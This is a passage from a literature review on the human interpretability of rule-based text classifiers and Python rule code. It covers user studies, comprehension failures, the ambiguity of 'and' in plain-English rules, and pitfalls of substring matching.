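Making the rules more readable also lowered performance, as the combined rules scored 0.12 below the original 188. Yang and colleagues conclude that human expertise produced better generalisation than supervised learning alone, but the weighted rules, which came from supervised learning alone, did better than the people's rules. The people's rules are much easier to inspect, which may justify their lower score in a legal setting.

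The study can't show how much the data scientists relied on their understanding of the rules. HEIDL displayed accuracy scores throughout, so they could have chosen rules partly by score. A comparison group that saw the scores but not the rules' conditions would have helped to separate the effect of understanding the rules from the effect of seeing the scores. The only other direct evidence described here on correcting text rules is RuleChef's single round of feedback, which came from its developers.

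### Who can read logic or code

Many people can't reliably use even simple rules without training. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, almost half of those who took part, because they failed a basic comprehension check. Some online participants rush to get paid, as Lage and colleagues point out, so this figure doesn't measure how many people can't follow rules. But the published accuracies cover only people who had already shown they could follow them. The user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), which showed people decision trees alongside rule lists or rule sets, assumed they already had some familiarity with decision trees.

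There is even less evidence about code. None of these studies tested whether people who can't program understand a Python function, so it is safest to call such functions readable to programmers.

Translating rules into ordinary sentences doesn't necessarily make them easier to understand. In pilot tests, Lage and colleagues found that rule sets seemed easier to follow than the same content in paragraphs. Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote their rules as plain sentences, often with the word "simultaneously" to show that all the conditions must hold. They then added quiz questions that people could answer only by noticing that two conditions joined by "and" could not both be true. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for rules about mushrooms.

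Some of these people may have found the new questions hard for other reasons, but "and" is ambiguous in English. "Friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who are not colleagues, whereas a rule requiring "friend AND colleague" excludes them. Among people who passed the harder quiz, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

First-order rules are also easy to mistranslate. One of RuleNN's rules for communication requires an action whose verb is "inform" or "transmit" and whose object is "notice". A reader could naturally translate this as "the sentence mentions transmitting something and has a notice as an object". That translation fits "The buyer keeps the notice and transmits the payment", but the rule doesn't match it, because no single action meets both conditions.

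Readers can miss smaller differences in Python code. The test `"not" in text.split()` checks for the whole word "not", while `"not" in text` also matches those letters inside "another". Most people would translate both as "the text contains 'not'", but only the second is true for "another good film". Showing a sentence on which the rule fires and a similar one on which it doesn't would help readers notice the difference, whether or not they can read the code.
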